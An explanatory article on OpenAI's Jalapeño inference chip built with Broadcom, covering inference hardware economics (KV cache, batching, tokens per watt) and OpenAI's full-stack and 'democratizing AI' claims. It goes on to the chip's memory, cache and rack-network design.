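# Jalapeño and OpenAI's push to own its full compute stack

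## What a compute stack is and what inference demands of it

On 24 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the American chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator (a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models). Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reported that OpenAI wanted more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, whose chips had until recently handled almost all of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI (2026) put an engineering motive first in its launch statement, saying that a company that knows its own models and traffic in detail can design a chip to suit them.

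The chip is one layer of a compute stack, which is everything needed to deliver AI, from electricity to the product on a user's screen. The table lists the layers from the bottom up. Several of its examples come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Layer | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power and data centres | Electricity, cooling and a building | Colossus 2, a site of Elon Musk's xAI that relies heavily on its own generators |
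| Chips | Arithmetic | Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of accelerators |
| Memory | Fast storage beside the processor | HBM4, the stacked high-bandwidth memory in both Rubin and Jalapeño |
| Network | Links that let many chips run one model | Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch |
| Low-level software | Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a chip | CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform |
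| Models | The trained system itself | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, an OpenAI coding model |
| Products | What people use and pay for | ChatGPT |

The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of taste. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes a "five layer cake" that starts with land, power and the building shell and ends with applications, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a keynote in March. Friar's (2026) essay for OpenAI, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, adds devices made for AI as a further layer on top.

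### From training to the two phases of an answer

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and takes weeks. Inference runs the trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer requests, and has to respond in seconds or less. Jalapeño is an inference chip, so OpenAI remains "highly dependent on Nvidia, among others" for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

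In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) of Google write that inference systems were historically scaled-down training systems, with fewer or smaller chips. As of January 2026, they knew of no GPU or TPU (Google's own accelerator) designed solely for language-model inference. They think this matters because half of inference is quite unlike training.

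A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a request arrives, the system first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it, in a phase called decode. According to *PackInfer* (2026), a paper on speeding up inference, prefill determines how long a user waits for the first token, and decode determines the wait between tokens.

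The KV cache connects the two phases. In every layer of the model, each token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Earlier keys and values do not change, so the system stores them in the cache instead of computing them again. Prefill builds the cache, and each decode step reads all of it and adds one entry.

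It can get very large. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes, with 16-bit numbers, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the two bytes of each number. (A head is one of several parallel comparisons within a layer.) For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 140 GB of weights, the formula gives 1.3 GB at a length of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. That is for a single conversation. Four conversations of the greater length would need more memory for their caches than the model needs for its weights.

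Prefill and decode run into different limits because they do very different amounts of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory. Patel and Singh use the standard roofline model to analyze this. If P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth and I the number of operations per byte fetched, then the chip can run no faster than the smaller of P and B × I. Memory bandwidth is therefore the limit when I is below P/B, and arithmetic speed is the limit when I is above it.

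*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch, lists Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator, at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with 3.3 TB/s (terabytes per second) of memory bandwidth. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a threshold of around 300 operations per byte. In decode for one user, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight it fetches, or one operation per byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the chip can use each weight it fetches for all 1,000 tokens, which makes about 1,000 operations per byte, well above the threshold. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of this decode, while the speed of this prefill depends mostly on arithmetic capacity.

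Chip development has favoured prefill. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### Many users or fast answers

Suppose a model has to read 500 GB of weights for each decoding step and the memory delivers 10 TB/s. Reading the weights alone takes 50 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of working before its answer, that user waits more than eight minutes.

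One remedy is batching. If 100 users are waiting for their next token at the same moment, the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to all 100 requests. It then produces 2,000 tokens a second instead of 20, though each user still gets only 20. The other remedy is to split the weights across several accelerators. Ten accelerators that hold 50 GB each can read their portions simultaneously, which cuts the step to 5 milliseconds and gives each user up to 200 tokens a second.

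Spreading the work across chips adds communication time, because the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer. Erdil's simplest model assumes four exchanges per layer, each of which takes longer as the number of chips grows. Under this model, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second per user. Each token then takes about 4.3 milliseconds, of which communication takes about 2.6 by Erdil's formula. Adding more chips makes the answer slower. Erdil concludes that at scale network delay constrains inference more than memory bandwidth does.

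Sharing has its own limit, and it comes from the KV cache. Users can share the weights, but each has a separate conversation and so a separate cache. Say that every user in the example brings 5 GB of cache, which the chip must read at each step on top of the 500 GB of weights:

| Users sharing a step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
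| 1 | 50.5 ms | 19.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 ms | 16.7 | 333 |
| 100 | 100 ms | 10 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 250 ms | 4 | 1,600 |

The first 20 users slow each other down only slightly. Beyond that, every gain in throughput (the tokens that the whole system produces per second) makes each user's output slower. Total output cannot exceed 2,000 tokens a second, because at that rate reading the caches alone would use all the bandwidth. The memory also has to hold every user's cache, which takes 2,000 GB for 400 users.

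Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A chip serving one user can therefore leave most of the weights unread, but this helps much less with a full batch. If each token uses one expert in 32, and tokens choose independently, Erdil's formula implies that 100 users together use about 96% of the experts, so the chip reads nearly all of them.

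An operator therefore chooses a point on a curve, with cheap, slow tokens at one end and fast, expensive ones at the other. Buyers seem to care a good deal about speed. Erdil could match the model to commercial providers' prices and speeds only by assuming that a token's value to the customer rises with roughly the cube of speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. This is inferred from a simplified model rather than a survey of customers, but it suggests why providers don't all sell the cheapest, slowest tokens.

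Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of servers, each tuned to its phase. The KV cache then has to cross the network before the answer can begin. Shan and colleagues add that the mix of long prompts and long answers shifts through the day, and that each shift leaves chips in one group idle while requests queue for the other.

### Tokens per kilowatt

Operators of large AI systems increasingly judge computers by how much work they do per unit of electricity, rather than by the usual measure of work per dollar, because they can buy chips sooner than they can get a grid connection. The International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, forecasts that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice their 2025 consumption. It also describes developers in the United States turning to on-site gas generation because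 grid connections take so long, then facing a shortage of turbines. Shan and colleagues report that data-centre power, rather than budget or floor space, currently limits OpenAI.

When a site's power is fixed, its output depends on throughput per kilowatt, the number of tokens it handles per second for each kilowatt drawn. Because a watt is one joule per second, this is equivalent to measuring tokens per unit of energy. A 100-megawatt site whose systems handle 10,000 tokens per second per kilowatt produces a billion tokens a second. If new chips double the efficiency, the site produces two billion on the same connection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Huang told an audience at the Computex trade fair in Taiwan that for an owner of one gigawatt "throughput per watt is revenues". This argument favors the expensive, efficient chips that Huang sells, and it assumes that customers will buy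 every token. An operator with spare power and a tight budget would do better to measure tokens per dollar.

There is also a trade-off between energy efficiency and speed. Patel and Singh cite estimates, for an older manufacturing process, that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few. Much of the energy in decode therefore goes into moving data, and a large batch spreads the energy used to fetch each weight over many users. A system tends to reach its highest throughput per kilowatt when it serves each user slowly, so two chips' figures are comparable only at the same speed per user.

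### Vertical integration

Vertical integration means that a company does for itself what it used to buy from suppliers or leave to distributors. It can integrate one layer of the stack and buy the next, and it can do only some of the work within a layer. An integrated company can still offer its products to others. Nvidia, which Huang calls "vertically integrated but horizontally open", develops chips, systems and software libraries together, then supplies them to every large cloud company.

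With chips, a company can take any of four positions: it can design them, manufacture them, own them or rent them.

A chip's designers choose how much arithmetic capacity and memory bandwidth it has and what kind of network it uses, and these choices determine what it does well. OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño. Broadcom supplied networking technology and turned the design into a physical layout that a factory can produce. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks.

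Chip manufacturing is a separate business from design, and very few firms can make the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. It also makes accelerators for Nvidia, which has no chip factories of its own. A designer without a factory depends on the manufacturer for the number of chips it gets, and on memory makers for the memory stacks that sit beside them. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and companies that design their own processors still face it.

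Whoever buys a chip bears the risk that it will sit idle or become outdated. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in hosting GPUs, takes on that risk for customers who rent. Those customers can leave when their contracts end, but they pay a markup. In comparing generations of Nvidia chips, Erdil assumed that the cloud provider's markup was a third of the rental price.

One company can hold several of these positions at once. In early December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported negotiations over a data centre that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The data centre would hold about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips, so OpenAI would run a processor it designed in a rented building.

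## What OpenAI said in June 2026 about the full stack and democratizing AI

OpenAI expects Jalapeño to save it money. In its launch statement, the company presented the chip as part of a broader strategy to build the full stack behind its products. It defined "democratizing AI" as getting advanced models into more people's daily lives by making them "available, dependable, and affordable enough".

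OpenAI connects the two ideas with a loop it calls a flywheel. Better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, which allows better training and serving and leads to better models. Those models make better products, which bring in revenue that pays for the next round of infrastructure. OpenAI expects AI to become more capable and less expensive "for everyone" as the cycle repeats.

### Who said it

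The statement is bylined only "OpenAI" and quotes two people from the company, president and co-founder Greg Brockman and Richard Ho, who leads its hardware programme. Brockman comes closest to talking about democratizing AI, expressing a hope of pushing advanced AI "toward broader access". Ho's quotation is about engineering, but he also told Axios that bringing AGI (artificial general intelligence) to all of humanity requires efficient, cost-effective computing.

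The statement mentions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, only as one of the two people who received the chip from Broadcom's executives. The definition of democratizing is therefore the company's, not Altman's. When OpenAI published test results in August, Altman commented, "we made a chip and it is fast", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026).

Altman had explained the spending at more length in October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. He said OpenAI aimed to build very capable AI and deploy it in a way that benefits people, and that this takes a great deal of infrastructure. Asked in passing whether OpenAI was still building its own chip, he said only that there was a plan and that it would make sense in a few months. In Semafor's view, given in *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026), Altman saw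 early that computing infrastructure would become an area of competition.

Commentators also compared OpenAI to Apple. Newsio's *OpenAI's hyperscaler ambitions are being put to the test* (2025) likened Altman's deals and products to what Apple did for smartphones and Microsoft for PCs. The day after the launch, *GPT Designs GPT* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argued that OpenAI wanted to copy Apple's closed loop of chips, systems and applications rather than become the next Nvidia.

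OpenAI's statement does not mention Apple, and OpenAI executives have shown little enthusiasm for such comparisons. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that OpenAI was becoming the Windows of AI, Altman replied, "I always struggle with the historical analogies". Brockman discussed Apple on stage shortly before the launch, in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), but as a possible competitor whose new Siri assistant might rival ChatGPT.

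### Where the flywheel could stick

The step from better infrastructure to cheaper computing has the most evidence, since OpenAI had working samples in June and measurements by August. But it still depends on chips arriving in quantity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described 2026 as a year of small prototype runs, with full production not expected until early 2028. First-generation custom chips also often fall short of early promises and need several revisions, according to the same article.

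Whether more work per watt also means more work per dollar depends on the price of the hardware. Suppose a rack of bought accelerators costs $10 an hour to own and $2 an hour to power and house. If OpenAI's own rack does twice the work on the same power and costs the same to own, the cost of each answer halves. If it costs twice as much to own, OpenAI pays $22 an hour for twice the work, and each answer is only 8% cheaper. The more expensive rack could still be worth having where power is the limit, because it doubles what the site can produce.

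SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Nvidia's GB200 rack, so an advantage over one generation of Nvidia chips may not last into the next.

Cheaper computing does not lead as easily to better models, because Jalapeño does not train them. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the first time it had used so many for one run. Jalapeño can help indirectly by handling some user requests, which frees Nvidia chips for training. But if usage grows as fast as the flywheel requires, user requests may take up the freed chips. OpenAI told Axios that it was considering using its own chips for training too, which would connect cheaper computing directly to better models.

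Better models do not always make better products, either. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had finished training the stronger GPT-4 around August. Brockman recalled that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the product, and that staff who had used GPT-4 saw only flaws in the older model. ChatGPT was a huge success anyway. Brockman also conceded that people who use chat instead of a search engine may not benefit directly from a smarter model.

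The case is stronger for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Brockman told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT's plugins, a 2023 attempt to connect it to other services, failed because the models weren't ready. The models at the time could handle about three connections at once, and models can now handle hundreds.

A popular product can still lose money, since every answer costs money to produce and many users pay nothing. OpenAI dropped Sora, its video product, despite what Brockman called "amazing technology", because it was short of computing capacity and had other priorities. Altman told Stratechery that AI would be nowhere near a winner-take-all market. If several companies cut their costs at once, they may have to pass most of the savings on to customers. That would make AI more affordable but leave OpenAI with less to reinvest, for example in new data centres.

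Much of the spending has to come before there is revenue to reinvest. Stratechery's interviewer cited a Financial Times calculation that put OpenAI's infrastructure deals at about a trillion dollars, and asked who would pay. Altman said he expected OpenAI's revenue to cover it, but that the company would help its partners with financing "ahead of revenue". He called the plan a "company scale bet" and said "we will find out" whether it was the right decision.

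Altman said that electricity, power equipment, chip factory capacity and consumer demand all had to be in place at once. This differs from a cycle in which each stage pays for the next. If demand came late, OpenAI and its partners could be paying for unused buildings and chips.

### Lower prices

"Democratizing" can mean lower prices, wider access or shared control. OpenAI's definition covers prices and access, and leaves out control.

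AI prices were already falling quickly before Jalapeño served any customers. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop that is far steeper than the average.

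Costs kept falling into the autumn. According to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI planned only to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year, so the chip is very unlikely to explain the lower cost.

At a 13-fold yearly fall, costs halve roughly every three and a quarter months. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems at peak throughput. If OpenAI turned that entire gain into lower prices, they would fall by about as much as the existing trend lowers them in two or three months. This comparison somewhat understates the chip's contribution, because better hardware is part of the trend and its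 gains multiply those from better software. Still, it suggests that Jalapeño is one contribution among many to cheaper AI.

Epoch's estimate also holds the quality of the answer constant. Someone who always moves to the newest model, or who gives an agent longer and longer tasks, may pay more every year even as the price of any particular ability falls sharply.

OpenAI and its competitors will determine whether customers see the savings from Jalapeño. If OpenAI charged $2 for a batch of answers that cost $1 to produce, and the new chip cut that cost to 60 cents, it could lower the price to $1.20 and keep its 50% margin, or leave the price alone and earn 70%. In its August results, OpenAI says it expects the gains both to make AI more affordable and to improve "operating leverage", by which it means revenue growing faster than the cost of serving customers. eWeek notes that OpenAI is preparing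 to sell shares to the public and that investors will want a path to real margins. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep some of the savings.

### Wider access

ChatGPT was widely available before OpenAI had its own chip. Brockman told Stratechery that a billion people use it, including perhaps a third of the US population every week. Far fewer people use agents, about 10 to 20 million by the estimate Brockman gave in the interview with Kantrowitz.

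A cheaper inference chip could make more difference to agents than to chat. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task and produce far more text than a chatbot does in answering a question, so its costs and delays add up. If Jalapeño allows OpenAI to offer agents to people on cheap or free plans, that would widen access, which slightly faster chat replies would not do. In its statement, OpenAI promises that Codex, its coding agent, could take more steps with less waiting. It also promises more dependable access at busy times, which would help people who already have an account and keep running into limits.

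Besides computing capacity, access depends on decisions about who may use the most capable systems, and more efficient chips don't change those decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in anticipation of models that would be good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Brockman told Stratechery that the instinct to restrict such models heavily had delayed defenders.

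### Shared control

One can object that a chip reserved for one company's use concentrates control, however many people use the results. Nvidia sells its accelerators to many cloud companies, whose customers can rent them to run the models they choose. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that Jalapeño is for internal use, although OpenAI has not ruled out a wider rollout. OpenAI designed the chip to run all language models and tested it on models from other developers, but for now outsiders benefit from it only through OpenAI's services, on OpenAI's terms.

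The chip also uses factory capacity, memory and electricity that other companies want. A Jalapeño chip that OpenAI no longer needs has no obvious second owner, while a used GPU can go to a university or a small cloud company.

Ho told Axios that the advantage for OpenAI was "full stack control." Tan said in the same article that a company wanting to lead in AI should not rely on somebody else's GPU. Both were explaining why OpenAI should have more control, and neither proposed sharing it.

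OpenAI says in its launch statement that inference is where AI reaches people. Students, small businesses and researchers can benefit from a processor without owning it, but they need a service that is quick, reliable and cheap. OpenAI says it can provide a better service by designing more of the stack itself.

This is a good answer to a question about benefits, but it doesn't cover what happens to users if OpenAI raises its prices, withdraws a model or forbids a use. Users have some protection because they can switch to a competitor. Jalapeño may even increase competition in the chip market, because every large buyer with a workable chip of its own weakens Nvidia's position. Control over chips can therefore spread across more companies while each AI company gains more control over its own service.

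OpenAI has endorsed a broader standard when discussing models with strong hacking abilities. Brockman told Stratechery that it was very important for such capabilities not to be confined to a few labs, and that "broad distribution of power" was part of OpenAI's mission. By that standard, GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download, does more to distribute power than Jalapeño. Its users can run it on hardware they choose, change it, and keep using it if OpenAI stops supporting it.

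The chip programme might directly help outsiders in one way. OpenAI used its own models to speed up the design of Jalapeño, and suggested in its launch statement that AI-assisted design could lower the cost of computing across the industry and "help democratize access". Brockman said that OpenAI could now take this expertise to other hardware companies. How much that spreads control will depend on what OpenAI shares and with whom.

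### Friar's narrower aim

Two months after the launch, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a more modest account of the full stack in an essay. Its central section is titled "Build for breadth, own for leverage", which in practice means buying from many suppliers and taking direct control only where closer integration can improve the whole system.

The June statement listed chip architecture, kernels, memory systems, networking, scheduling and deployment among the things OpenAI was designing. Friar describes a wider stack, from data centres to devices, but claims less of it for OpenAI. The essay names ten outside companies in its portfolio, and calls Microsoft's computing capacity and Nvidia's chips foundational to OpenAI's growth. It describes Jalapeño as "a credible first-party path alongside the accelerators we use from other partners".

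The June announcement had also mentioned partners, so this is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, but it changes what would count as success. OpenAI is a long way from owning every layer. If the goal is leverage, though, a chip that handles a modest share of the work may be enough, because OpenAI can point to it when negotiating with suppliers. Friar writes of preserving "credible choice" among suppliers and of maintaining "pricing discipline". If OpenAI spent $10 billion a year on other companies' accelerators and Jalapeño's existence led their makers to charge 5% less, OpenAI would save $500 million a year on chips it did not design. But the threat to use its own chip instead will remain weak until Broadcom can deliver Jalapeño in volume.

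Friar also credits software with much of the reduction in costs. In one example from the essay, GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on an index of coding agents while using 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. Halving the output tokens needed for a task roughly halves the decode work on any chip, including Nvidia's.

### The appeal to Jevons

Friar expects efficiency to increase the total use of AI, and calls this the Jevons paradox. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper steam power made engines worth using in many more places.

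The effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call elasticity. Suppose a new chip doubles efficiency and OpenAI halves its prices. With a constant elasticity of *e*, usage grows by a factor of 2<sup>*e*</sup>. Each answer needs half the computing and brings in half the money, so total computing and revenue both change by a factor of 2<sup>*e*</sup>/2.

| Elasticity of demand | Usage after prices halve | Total computing and total revenue |
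|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 1.4 times as much |

Usage goes up in every row, but the Jevons paradox occurs only when elasticity is above 1. If OpenAI passes on all its savings, the flywheel also requires elasticity above 1, because otherwise lower prices reduce OpenAI's revenue. Friar's essay gives examples of work that would become worthwhile, such as reviewing every contract a company has, but no estimate of elasticity.

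Recent history is consistent with a high figure. The cost of a given ability has fallen sharply while demand for computing has kept growing. But models have also become much more capable, and people would have used them more even at constant prices, so the two effects are hard to separate.

In June, Semafor described AI tools as capped by a mismatch between supply and demand. While computing is scarce, a company with customers waiting can sell the extra output of a more efficient chip at the old price. Usage then rises because the company is meeting demand that already existed, and customers get shorter queues or higher limits instead of lower bills. The company needs to cut prices only once supply catches up.

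Jevons's observation worried him because he thought Britain would run out of coal. OpenAI's similar problem is that efficiency may not reduce its need for power or other companies' chips. In its August results, OpenAI said it expects to need more computing "from every available source" and will continue to deploy Nvidia's accelerators widely.

Total consumption can also rise without an increase in the number of users, since a few large companies running agents around the clock could account for most of the growth. Nearly all of Friar's examples are of this type, with firms analysing every customer and running live financial scenarios, whereas the June statement listed students first among the beneficiaries.

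## How the Jalapeño chip and its racks work

The Jalapeño package contains one large compute die that does the arithmetic, six stacks of HBM4 memory around it, and a smaller chiplet that handles connections to the rest of the system. Tom's Hardware inferred most of this from photographs in its June article *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, before OpenAI had given any specifications. OpenAI presented the details in late August at Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers.

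The published figures mix two versions of the chip, A0, which was the first to come back from the factory, and B0, a revision of it. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's test results all come from A0, while the 13.4 petaflops (13.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) quoted for 4-bit arithmetic is for B0, which was still in the factory in August. They put B0's improvement in performance per watt over A0 at roughly 25%.

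Most of the specifications below come from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a slide-by-slide account of the talk. The 8-bit figure and the clock speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, and the details of the memory stacks and manufacturing processes come from ComputerBase's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026).

| Specification | Figure | Version of the silicon |
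|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic (MXFP4) | 13.4 petaflops | B0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (MXFP8) | 3.4 petaflops | Listed beside the B0 figure |
| Clock speed | 1.70 GHz, with 1.80 GHz planned | 1.70 GHz is the speed of the lab samples |
| Memory | 216 GB of HBM4, in six stacks of 36 GB | Given for the package, without a revision |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | Given for the package, without a revision |
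| Power rating | 700 W | Used for the A0 tests and for comparing B0 with Rubin |
| Process | TSMC's 3 nm: N3P for the compute die, N3E for the chiplet | N3P given for B0 |

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is too few to represent a model's weights well. The MXFP4 format gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale factor, so one block can hold tiny numbers and the next much larger ones. Jalapeño depends heavily on this format because a model that needs 8-bit precision gets only a quarter of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, which would slow prefill much more than decode.

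Tom's Hardware finds Jalapeño's raw figures barely impressive next to those of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which reaches 15 petaflops at 4-bit precision. But Blackwell Ultra is rated at 1,400 W, twice as much as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues give 17.5 petaflops for one compute die of Nvidia's newer Rubin at 900 to 1,150 W, or 15 to 19 teraflops per watt, compared with 19 for Jalapeño.

### Reading the prompt

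Suppose a user sends Codex a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000. A host server with ordinary processors receives the request and passes it to the accelerators. The accelerators mostly multiply matrices, one holding the numbers that represent the tokens and the other holding the model's weights.

Jalapeño does this in a grid of multipliers. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. The numbers for the tokens then enter from one side and move one cell across each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the incoming number by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the cell above, and sends the new total to the cell below. The finished sums come out at the bottom.

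Engineers call this a weight-stationary systolic array, and Google's TPUs use one. TechInsights inferred from OpenAI's patents that Jalapeño does too, and Shan and colleagues describe the chip the same way. Holding the weights in place saves energy in prefill, when the chip applies each weight to all 8,000 tokens of the prompt, but saves very little in decode for a single user.

Large grids also waste capacity on matrices that do not fit them. For example, a grid of 256 × 256 cells must process a 300 × 300 block of weights in four pieces, three of them mostly empty, and uses 34% of its capacity. A grid of 64 × 64 cells needs 25 pieces and uses 88%. Sizes that fit poorly are common when many chips share a model, because each chip gets only a strip of each matrix.

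Jalapeño's engine accepts smaller matrix shapes than those of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or the chips of the start-up Etched. Shan and colleagues say that the large grids in those chips can require large batches or exactly divisible matrix sizes to work efficiently. But smaller shapes take more wiring and energy, because the chip has to deliver more numbers for the same arithmetic. Each incoming number is used in 256 multiplications in a grid 256 cells wide but only 64 in a grid 64 cells wide, so the smaller grid needs four times as many numbers.

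Language models perform some operations other than matrix multiplication, such as turning the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to one. Each core handles these with a vector engine, which applies one operation to many numbers at once. Each core also has a scalar engine for control and addresses. OpenAI designed the chip to tolerate manufacturing defects. It can still run with a faulty core or memory channel switched off.

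### Memory beside each core

When prefill ends, the KV cache for the prompt is in memory and decode can begin. OpenAI calculated that if memory bandwidth were the only limit, a 128-chip rack could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI acknowledged the real system falls well short of this.

Fixed delays explain much of the gap. If a model has 60 layers and reads 1 TB of weights for each token, 128 chips sharing the work would take about 8.5 microseconds per layer to read them, or half a millisecond in all. That would allow nearly 2,000 tokens a second. If starting operations, waiting for the first data to arrive and combining results add 20 microseconds per layer, the rate falls to about 590. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise it only to 690, but halving the delays would raise it to 900.

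OpenAI therefore tried to shorten the path between memory and the arithmetic units. On a GPU, every core can reach the entire memory through a shared system of caches and connections. This is convenient for programmers, but the path is long and the cores compete for it. Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each with its own portion of HBM4 nearby. If memory and bandwidth are divided evenly, each core slice gets about 3.4 GB and 240 GB/s.

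A short path also means a core doesn't have to request data as far in advance. If data takes 500 nanoseconds to arrive, a slice must have about 120 KB on the way at all times to use its full 240 GB/s of bandwidth. At 250 nanoseconds, it needs half as much. A GPU can hide long delays by giving each core plenty of other work, but a small batch may not contain enough.

The weights and the KV cache stay in their slices, and the cores exchange results instead. For example, a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights occupies about 34 MB at 4 bits per weight. Each of the 64 slices holds 128 of the matrix's columns and multiplies them by the matching part of a token's numbers. This gives 64 partial results, which the chip must add together. At 16 bits per number, they total about 1 MB, or a thirtieth of the weights' size.

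Jalapeño has a separate high-bandwidth network for this addition. It handles only common patterns of combining and synchronizing data, while a general on-chip network carries everything else, including traffic to other chips. Because the patterns are few and known in advance, the cores can often do arithmetic while the results travel. Shan and colleagues attribute large power savings over Nvidia's and Google's chips to the simpler memory and network design.

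The drawback is that software has to put each piece of data in the right place. If it divides a KV cache evenly, with 100 MB in each slice, the cores can read the whole cache in about 0.4 milliseconds. If one slice holds 200 MB, its core needs 0.8 milliseconds, and the other 63 have to wait. A core also takes longer to reach data in another core's slice, so poor placement could cancel the benefit of having slices.

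### Caches in place of scratchpads

Each core also needs a small, fast memory for the numbers it is about to use. In most AI accelerators this is a scratchpad, which the program manages itself. The program requests a block of data from main memory, does other work, then waits at a barrier until the block has arrived. Programmers know exactly what the scratchpad contains, but each request and barrier adds a small delay.

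Jalapeño has a cache for recently used data, as ordinary processors do, and prefetching brings in more data before the core needs it. The core can also run instructions out of order, so while one instruction waits for data, the core can run a later one whose data has already arrived. Shan and colleagues describe this design as a large departure from other accelerators and say it avoids delays that a GPU has to spread over a lot of work.

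However, timing becomes harder to predict. A prefetch that starts too late leaves the core idle, while one that starts too early may push out data the core still needs. TechInsights likewise describes software-managed transfers as more deterministic. To address this, OpenAI has Codex search for a good prefetching pattern for each matrix shape.

This complicates OpenAI's description of Jalapeño as a "clear, predictable programming target". The location of data and the communication between cores are explicit, but finding out whether data will be in the cache when it is needed takes measurement, which suits an automated search better than a human programmer.

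### The rack pair and its network

OpenAI deploys Jalapeño in pairs of racks, one for the accelerators and one for the host servers. The accelerator rack has 16 trays of eight chips, 128 in all. The host rack has 16 matching trays, each with two AMD processors, and eight cables connect each host tray to its accelerator tray. The engineers named the host trays Katsu, the accelerator trays Vindaloo and the network trays Chana, all after curries.

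Nvidia's Vera processor can also serve as the host. Ho called the choice of AMD "pragmatic" and thought the standalone version of Vera was "a little bit behind" in maturity (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*).

The accelerator rack draws about 130 kW and the host rack about 31 kW, although the site must reserve 50 kW for the host rack. Together the racks use about 1.25 kW per accelerator, nearly twice the chip's 700 W rating. The rest goes to host processors, switches, cooling and losses in power conversion.

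Each chip has 32 Ethernet links of 200 gigabits a second. It uses 24 of them, or 600 GB/s in each direction, to reach the other chips in its rack. These links connect every chip to the same six Broadcom switches, so data needs to pass through only one switch between any two chips. The 128 chips' links add up to 614 terabits a second, which equals the combined capacity of the six switches at 102.4 terabits a second each.

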